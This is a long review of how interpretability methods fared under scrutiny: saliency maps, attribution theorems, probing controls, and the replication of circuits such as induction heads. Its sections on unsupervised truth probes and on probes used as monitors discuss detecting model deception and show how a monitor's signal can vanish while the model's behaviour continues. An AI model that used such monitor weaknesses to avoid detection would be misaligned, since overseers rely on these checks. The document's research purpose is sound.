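The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters with random positive and negative coefficients, which leaves noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative coefficients, so the sum approaches the average, which is a copy of the image patch. Repeating this for every patch approximately recovers the input image. The result hardly depends on the class, because the positive coefficients have the same average for every class. For colour filters three pixels wide, about a thousand filters at most are enough for a close copy.

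In a trained network the recovery is only partial. Early filters respond mainly to edges and not to blank patches, so the background tends to disappear, which makes it look as if the network relies mainly on the object. Nie and colleagues altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed.

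Their theory also predicted that DeconvNet, a related method, would produce only noise in the small random network, but a readable picture once they added a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The results matched this prediction. So by studying why guided backpropagation failed, researchers learned something general about this family of methods that they would have missed if everyone had stopped using guided backpropagation.

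### Removing pixels and retraining

A map can depend on the network and still pick out the wrong pixels. One check is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's accuracy drops, but accuracy will drop whichever pixels are missing, because a photo full of holes is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos correctly, and 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

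They therefore added retraining to the test and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trained five new networks from scratch, and compared their accuracy with that of networks retrained after random pixels were removed. If a map is good, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. On three collections of photos, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy *less* than removing random ones. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better than random selection.

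So plain gradients passed the randomisation test but failed this one. The failure is hard to interpret, though, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If a retrained network can get the information it needs from pixels next to the ones the original network relied on, accuracy won't fall even if the map was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the map was meant to explain.

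The success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared is also in doubt. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that they could often improve a map's ROAR score by processing it without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, so a higher score doesn't show that a map contains more of it. The test favours blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so this bias may explain part of the two methods' advantage.

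### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

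An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. They see only the score for income and have to decide whether the model's output rises or falls with income near their own. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which their rule gives the right answer for models of each kind, in the worst case. Whatever rule they use,

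$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

which they could match by flipping a coin.

Because of the baseline, a complete score depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant. One can therefore keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. As a result, a model whose output rises with income and one whose output falls with it can give income the same score. The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which it nearly always does. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and most of these methods give correct answers for them.

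This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, retraining ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the experiments tested single pixels, and few people use a saliency map to find out what one pixel does.

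The theorem does not rule out plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases where a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms.

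### Critics of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map may stay the same after randomisation even if the method is sound. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks on which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photos, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photos for a random one.

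This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who had said that a trained network's filters determine which patches appear in the picture, because training on the paired photos may have changed those filters. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas the panda experiment and others by Nie and colleagues showed that guided maps barely change when one asks about a different class in the same network. Guided backpropagation can reveal something about a network's filters and still be a poor guide to why the network classified an image as "espresso" rather than "banana".

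Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how researchers compare the maps. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Random noise has no covariance with anything, so a method that outputs pure noise gets a nearly perfect score for changing. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

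Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers preserves some of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output can't depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a randomised layer carry much of the original signal past it, and the scores for the 1,000 classes stay correlated with their earlier values. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same too. But this objection is weaker once all the layers are random, and in the original experiment guided maps hadn't changed even then.

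When Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of photos with blurred patches instead, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients by a wide margin. But they didn't retrain the networks, and covering most of an object will lower the class score even if the map only traced the object. Some of the team had also helped invent LRP, another method that does badly under randomisation and well under blurring. Their involvement doesn't invalidate their proof about noise, which anyone can check.

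Integrated gradients has the strongest case for having passed the randomisation test after all. Two of its inventors argued in 2018 that it passes if the comparison uses signed scores instead of their absolute values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and found that all the image methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, at least without the multiplication by the input. This fits Nie and colleagues' explanation that methods fail because they modify the gradients.

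Yona and Greenfeld, like Binder and colleagues, still accept the principle behind the original test, that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. They deny that the test can rank the methods that pass it, or that failing it on one task rules out a method for every other task.

### Attention weights

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against reading attention weights as each word's share of the decision, even though the weights sum to one. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

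Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, but a network learns its attention together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded to some extent, but the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when given to a simpler model as a guide to which words mattered. On some datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains a network's predictions.

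Much of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Finding a second set of weights that leads to the same answer refutes the claim if an explanation has to be the only account of why the model gave its answer, but not if it only has to be one reasonable account. Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients was also weaker than it looked, since other researchers were questioning gradients at the same time. Both sides made claims that experiments could refute, but no experiment could have ended the argument unless they had first agreed on a definition.

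### Has practice changed?

Some developers of new methods now run the randomised-network control themselves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and includes a randomisation test of the resulting maps. The test closely follows the 2018 procedure and uses absolute correlations, apparently without taking into account Binder and colleagues' later warning that ignoring signs makes the results misleading.

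The control has also spread beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, as a minimum requirement, that every interpretability method, including probes and sparse autoencoders, also be run on a randomised network. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions pictured.

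People who apply these methods seem to have changed less. Bilodeau and colleagues listed uses of SHAP and integrated gradients in cancer diagnosis, intensive-care alerts and the design of clinical trials. In one trial study, researchers had taken scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which the theorem shows is an unsafe inference. Feature rankings remain common enough that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers practitioners and regulators a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is, along with case studies from finance. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different features from a correlated pair, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other.

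Guided backpropagation still had defenders in 2022. Counting the recent papers that use it, and how many of them run a randomised control, would show how widely the refutation has spread beyond the people who study these methods.

### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows which pixels led the network to its class | The map barely depends on the class, and on ordinary photos it survives full randomisation | Refuted |
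| Plain gradients depend on what the network learned | Held in reruns with new tasks and with text | Confirmed |
| Plain gradients show what the network used | Proved for sensitivity to very small changes, unreliable beyond that | Narrowed |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP show how changing a feature would change the output | The theorem, and near-chance results on eight datasets | Refuted |
| Integrated gradients are insensitive to the network's weights | They respond if one keeps the signs | Refuted |
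| The randomisation test can rank methods | Pure noise scores best | Refuted |
| A better remove-and-retrain score means a more informative map | Processing that adds no information raises the score | Refuted |
| Attention weights explain a model's output | They can offer one account on some tasks, but not the only one | Narrowed |

Three of the five refuted claims came from critics of saliency maps or from people using the critics' tests. The verdict on guided backpropagation is the most debatable. Yona and Greenfeld found tasks on which its maps were accurate, so the claim could be classed as narrowed to such tasks rather than refuted. But they knew the maps were accurate only because they had built the tasks so that just one object could determine the label. There is no such guarantee with an ordinary photo and network.

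## Narrowed claims: what a probe's accuracy shows

Probing has a different record from saliency maps. Most of the accuracies researchers measured with probes have held up, but later experiments narrowed what researchers can conclude from them. Claims often narrow in this way.

Suppose a probe reads a network's activations and gets the part of speech right for 97% of words. People have taken results like this to support three claims: that the activations contain the information, that the network has learned to encode it in a simple form, and that the network uses it to produce its outputs. A good score on new sentences is enough to show that the information is there. Showing that the network learned to encode it also requires comparing the network with something that learned nothing, and showing that the network uses it requires intervening on the activations.

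### What the early probes measured

Alain and Bengio knew that their probes' accuracy depended on how a layer represented information, as well as whether the information was there. A layer can't add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet probes on later layers of their image classifiers nearly always did better. They compared this to a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the file contain at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

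They also trained probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network itself. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers of random weights, so a fall in probe error across layers does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, made a more ambitious claim. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away even though it stands right next to it. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that would turn these steps into distances between activations:

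$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of steps between words } i \text{ and } j$$

They fitted $B$ on sentences with known trees, then rebuilt the trees of new sentences by linking the words that came out closest together. With activations from BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained to fill in hidden words, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%, and the same probe on a network with an untrained layer recovered 59.8%. The probe therefore missed fewer than half as many links with BERT as with the untrained layer. It needed only 64 to 128 dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional space. Hewitt and Manning concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the geometry of such models.

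Hewitt was more guarded in a blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. He wrote that people want to know whether a model has learned syntax, but they can use a probe to answer only the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes syntax in a way that this probe can extract.

A probe might also find the links between words through meaning rather than grammar. Anyone who knows what "chef" and "food" mean can guess much of a sentence's structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences that kept their grammar but had nonsense words in place of many real ones. On one probe, the average score of three language models fell by 15.4 percentage points, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that uses only each word and its position. On Hewitt and Manning's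 probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that doesn't use the words shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 scored lower than simply linking neighbouring words would.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell pointed out that the probes might be at fault rather than the models, since the probes had never seen nonsense words in training. Either way, the probes' scores on ordinary text were weaker evidence about grammar alone than they had seemed.

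### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, as long as the activations let it tell the words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "run" might always count as an adjective. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

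$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

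All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags almost as easily, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo learned. Hewitt and Liang also had a probe of this size predict which word each word depends on. It scored 92.3% on that task and 93.0% on an arbitrary rule.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there, which helps it memorise their labels.

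Critics accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore just to memorise each word's tag, which makes it unlike any real language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels. This score reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the information was to extract.

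*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later challenged the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. It tests a method that extracts the tags by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other experiments in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is still a good way to catch a probe that memorises, but it is not always reliable for comparing very different kinds of probe.

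### Reading sentiment from a random network

Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels, but researchers can also randomise the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a demonstration using a BERT model with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing about language. Yet when the researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 texts from the film site IMDb, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether the text was positive or negative.

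The likely explanation is that even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, and some trace of these numbers survives the random layers and the averaging. If "awful" occurs mostly in negative reviews, the probe can learn to associate that word's trace with negative sentiment. The probe learns the connection between words and sentiment, so the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

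A larger experiment in the same paper compared the trained BERT with 100 random copies, using 1,000 texts. If $k$ of the copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{101}$$

Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was reliably better than the random copies. For parts of speech, the middle layers were reliably better than the copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The word embeddings (the lists of numbers that the model starts from) accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, but the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better than the random copies.

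A probe's margin over guessing doesn't show that training put the information in the model. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since averaging over a text may discard what the trained layers add, and the later layers did show an upward trend. For a different model, the ablations by Tigges and colleagues gave better evidence than a probe's accuracy can.

### Information the network may not use

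Even when a probe passes all these controls, the information it finds may play no part in the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for the tense of new sentences. In one design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, while guessing would give 50%.

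Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy dropped to around 63%, but whether the task involved tense still made almost no difference. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where the network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with less capacity kept less information about it. The experiments show that incidental encoding happens, but none of these networks were transformers, so the results don't establish how common it is in current models.

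In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

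A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information from BERT didn't reduce its accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information reduced that accuracy drastically. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much removing the property would hurt BERT's word prediction, though six is a small sample.

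The 94% in the phrase result comes from a setting in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, as it does in training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues also suggested that earlier layers might use the information before the point where they removed it.

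Their removal method took too much out of the activations. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the method needed 765 projections to remove detailed parts of speech from activations with only 768 dimensions. Almost any model would fail after losing so much. Mean projection, a newer method, finds the average activation for each class of words and removes the direction that separates it from the average of all the others. It removes one direction per class, or 45 for detailed parts of speech. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal, with the result for removing random directions in brackets. Before any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

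| Property removed | Original method, 2020 | Original method, 2025 rerun | Mean projection, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 7.1% (12.3%) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 12.3% (56.5%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) |
| Broad part of speech | 61.9% (89.7%) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |

When the experiment was rerun with the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results no longer supported the claim that BERT used those two. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more damage, and random removal did almost none. This supported the original conclusion about these properties, but the effects were much smaller. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the phrase experiments, partly because they lacked the data.

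### Looking for truth without labels

If a language model encodes whether a statement is true, a probe might reveal when it says something it "knows" to be false. But people can only label statements whose truth they can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed to find this knowledge without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and one with "No" ($x^-$). After removing the average difference between the two endings, they trained a probe to give each statement a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising

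$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1-p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features of a model are likely to share it.

The probe has no labels to memorise, which avoids the problem that Hewitt and Liang had identified. But many properties other than truth satisfy the formula equally well, such as whether most people would agree with a statement. If most people would say yes to a question, the probe can give $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0, and otherwise the reverse. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero, even for questions that most people get wrong, so the formula can't distinguish popular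 belief from truth.

Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and then finds the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge. The method may still find truth in a particular dataset, but consistency alone can't show that it has. Researchers have to test the probe on questions with known answers, preferably ones where popular belief is wrong.

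### Probes as monitors

Researchers have also trained probes on labelled examples to detect deception and misuse, and companies now use some probes as monitors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 project in which the interpretability company Goodfire deployed probes at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information. Simple probes take little compute to run, and sparse autoencoders have failed to outperform them.

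A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads, as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behaviour. The distinction between presence and use therefore matters less for monitoring, while error rates and performance on new kinds of input matter more. For example, a probe might catch 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, even though the probe's accuracy is about 99%.

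Deception is also hard to label. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and collect the results, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. Only testing the probe on lies the model wasn't told to tell would distinguish the two. To be useful for monitoring, the probe also has to catch cases that a small text classifier reading the conversation would miss, or do the same job with less compute.

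A probe's signal can also fade while the behaviour associated with it continues. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that recognises when Pythia-70M, a very small model, is processing text it has memorised. Removing the probe's direction at one layer wiped out most of the signal there, but the model kept reciting the text, and the probability it gave to each correct token fell by at most about 11%. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. A monitor reading only the altered layer would have lost most of the signal while the recitation continued. The experiment covered only seven texts, but it is a reason to check any deception probe against the model's behaviour after the model is retrained or modified.

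### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that beats chance on new text shows that the activations contain the information | The test itself shows this, though random networks can pass it too | Confirmed |
| High accuracy shows that the network learned to encode the information | True only if the network also beats random versions of itself, as BERT does for parts of speech | Narrowed |
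| High accuracy shows that the network uses the information | Networks encode tense, and even noise, that their task doesn't require | Refuted |
| BERT's activations contain entire syntax trees | They contain most links, and part of the probe's success depends on word meaning | Narrowed |
| Selectivity shows how much a probe reveals about the network | Works for ordinary probes, but misleading for prompting | Narrowed |
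| BERT uses parts of speech to predict words | Held with more precise removal | Confirmed |
| BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries near its output | Mixed results in 2020, and the 2025 rerun left it out | Dropped |
| Consistency under negation singles out truth | Other properties are equally consistent | Refuted |

### Did later researchers heed the warnings?

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's control task with a new part-of-speech dataset, and Barez and colleagues teach selectivity in their 2026 overview. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to address a possible flaw in its own experiment. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will help when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often,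 so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The paper therefore includes a control that shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

Hewitt and Manning's probe is also still in use, but with a more modest interpretation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) adopts their method, including a 64-dimension limit, but treats the score as a measure of how "legible" a grammatical relation is in the activations. This is a good result by the reuse test, because the later study depends on the earlier finding and accounts for its limits.

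The warnings have not reached everyone. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cite the older removal method, and 59 that cite amnesic probing, without mentioning either of the two better methods the team tested. Some of these papers may only mention the older work in passing, but others used the method. The 2025 result with the random BERT also repeated a finding from 2016, when Alain and Bengio's probes did well on a network that had learned nothing.

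## Replication: do circuits found in one model hold in others?

Tracing a circuit has usually taken much more manual work than refitting a probe on another network, so many circuit claims are based on a single model and a single kind of prompt. This limits how much later research can build on them, because a circuit found in GPT-2 small won't help explain a newer model that does the task differently.

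Suppose a team reports that a handful of heads in GPT-2 small handle the phrase "not bad". Someone who asks whether the result replicates could be asking any of four questions:

1. Does the analysis rerun? Another person runs the same code on the same model and compares the numbers.
2. Does the result survive other reasonable settings, such as ablating a head with its average activation instead of zero?
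3. Does it hold for other prompts, such as longer reviews or "hardly bad"?
4. Does it hold in other models?

Rerunning a paper's code is reproduction, and testing its result with different settings, prompts or models is replication. If the code doesn't rerun, nobody can check the claim. If the result changes with the settings, it partly describes the measuring procedure. But a result that fails on other prompts or in other models may still be true of the original model and prompts.

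### When are two circuits the same?

Researchers identify an attention head by its layer and its number within that layer, so head 9.6 is number 6 in layer 9. The second number is arbitrary. If someone trains a network twice from different random starting weights, the same computation may end up in different heads, so "the same circuit" can't mean the same list of head numbers.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

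| Correspondence | What the two components share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott treats only the functional kind as necessary. The others make a claim of sameness more convincing, and they can come apart.

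Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size comes in nine versions with different random seeds and therefore different starting weights. Trott ran English stories through each model at 16 points in its training and measured the share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one just before it, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

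The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text, and somewhat earlier and more sharply in the larger models. The growth curves of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

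The heads' position in the network was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the only consistent trend was a weak tendency for them to form in the middle layers. Trott didn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not that its function does.

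### Induction heads

Few circuit findings have travelled as well as *induction heads*, which continue a sequence by copying what came next the last time. Take a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, another "Mrs". Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
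2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions where the preceding token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and attends to it.
3. The head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule that induction heads follow works for any pair of tokens. Researchers therefore detect these heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current token the first time.

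Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most *in-context learning* in large language models, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. They measured this by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

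They followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew abruptly early on, typically from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" during this window but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

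Two things that happen together needn't be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have gone against them. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because each key depends only on its own token. They changed the design so that each key $k_j$ could mix in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

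The network learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with this change should also show the jump, and they did. In deeper models, the jump came earlier than it did without the change.

The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models made only of attention layers, where removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, so they called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. They also named a rival explanation, that when induction heads form, models are learning to combine layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible too.

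In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Olsson and colleagues chose the other meaning as more general, noting that the two go together on average. Many later researchers took induction heads to be the main mechanism for both.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which two other teams had described in 2023. Function vector heads produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for a task, insert that average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, and measure how much the probability of the right answer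 rises.

At first, ablating either induction heads or function vector heads hurt the models' accuracy on 19 tasks. But heads that score high as one type also tend to score fairly high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads now did about as little damage as ablating random heads, so the earlier damage had come mostly from induction heads that also scored high as function vector heads. Ablating function vector heads still did a lot of damage.

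Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss, gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did, although the contrast shrank as models grew. So neither meaning of in-context learning can substitute for the other. The claim about induction heads holds for the loss measure but not for learning from examples in larger models. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to a different conclusion.

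Induction heads may still matter for how models acquire the ability. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training, which they didn't do.

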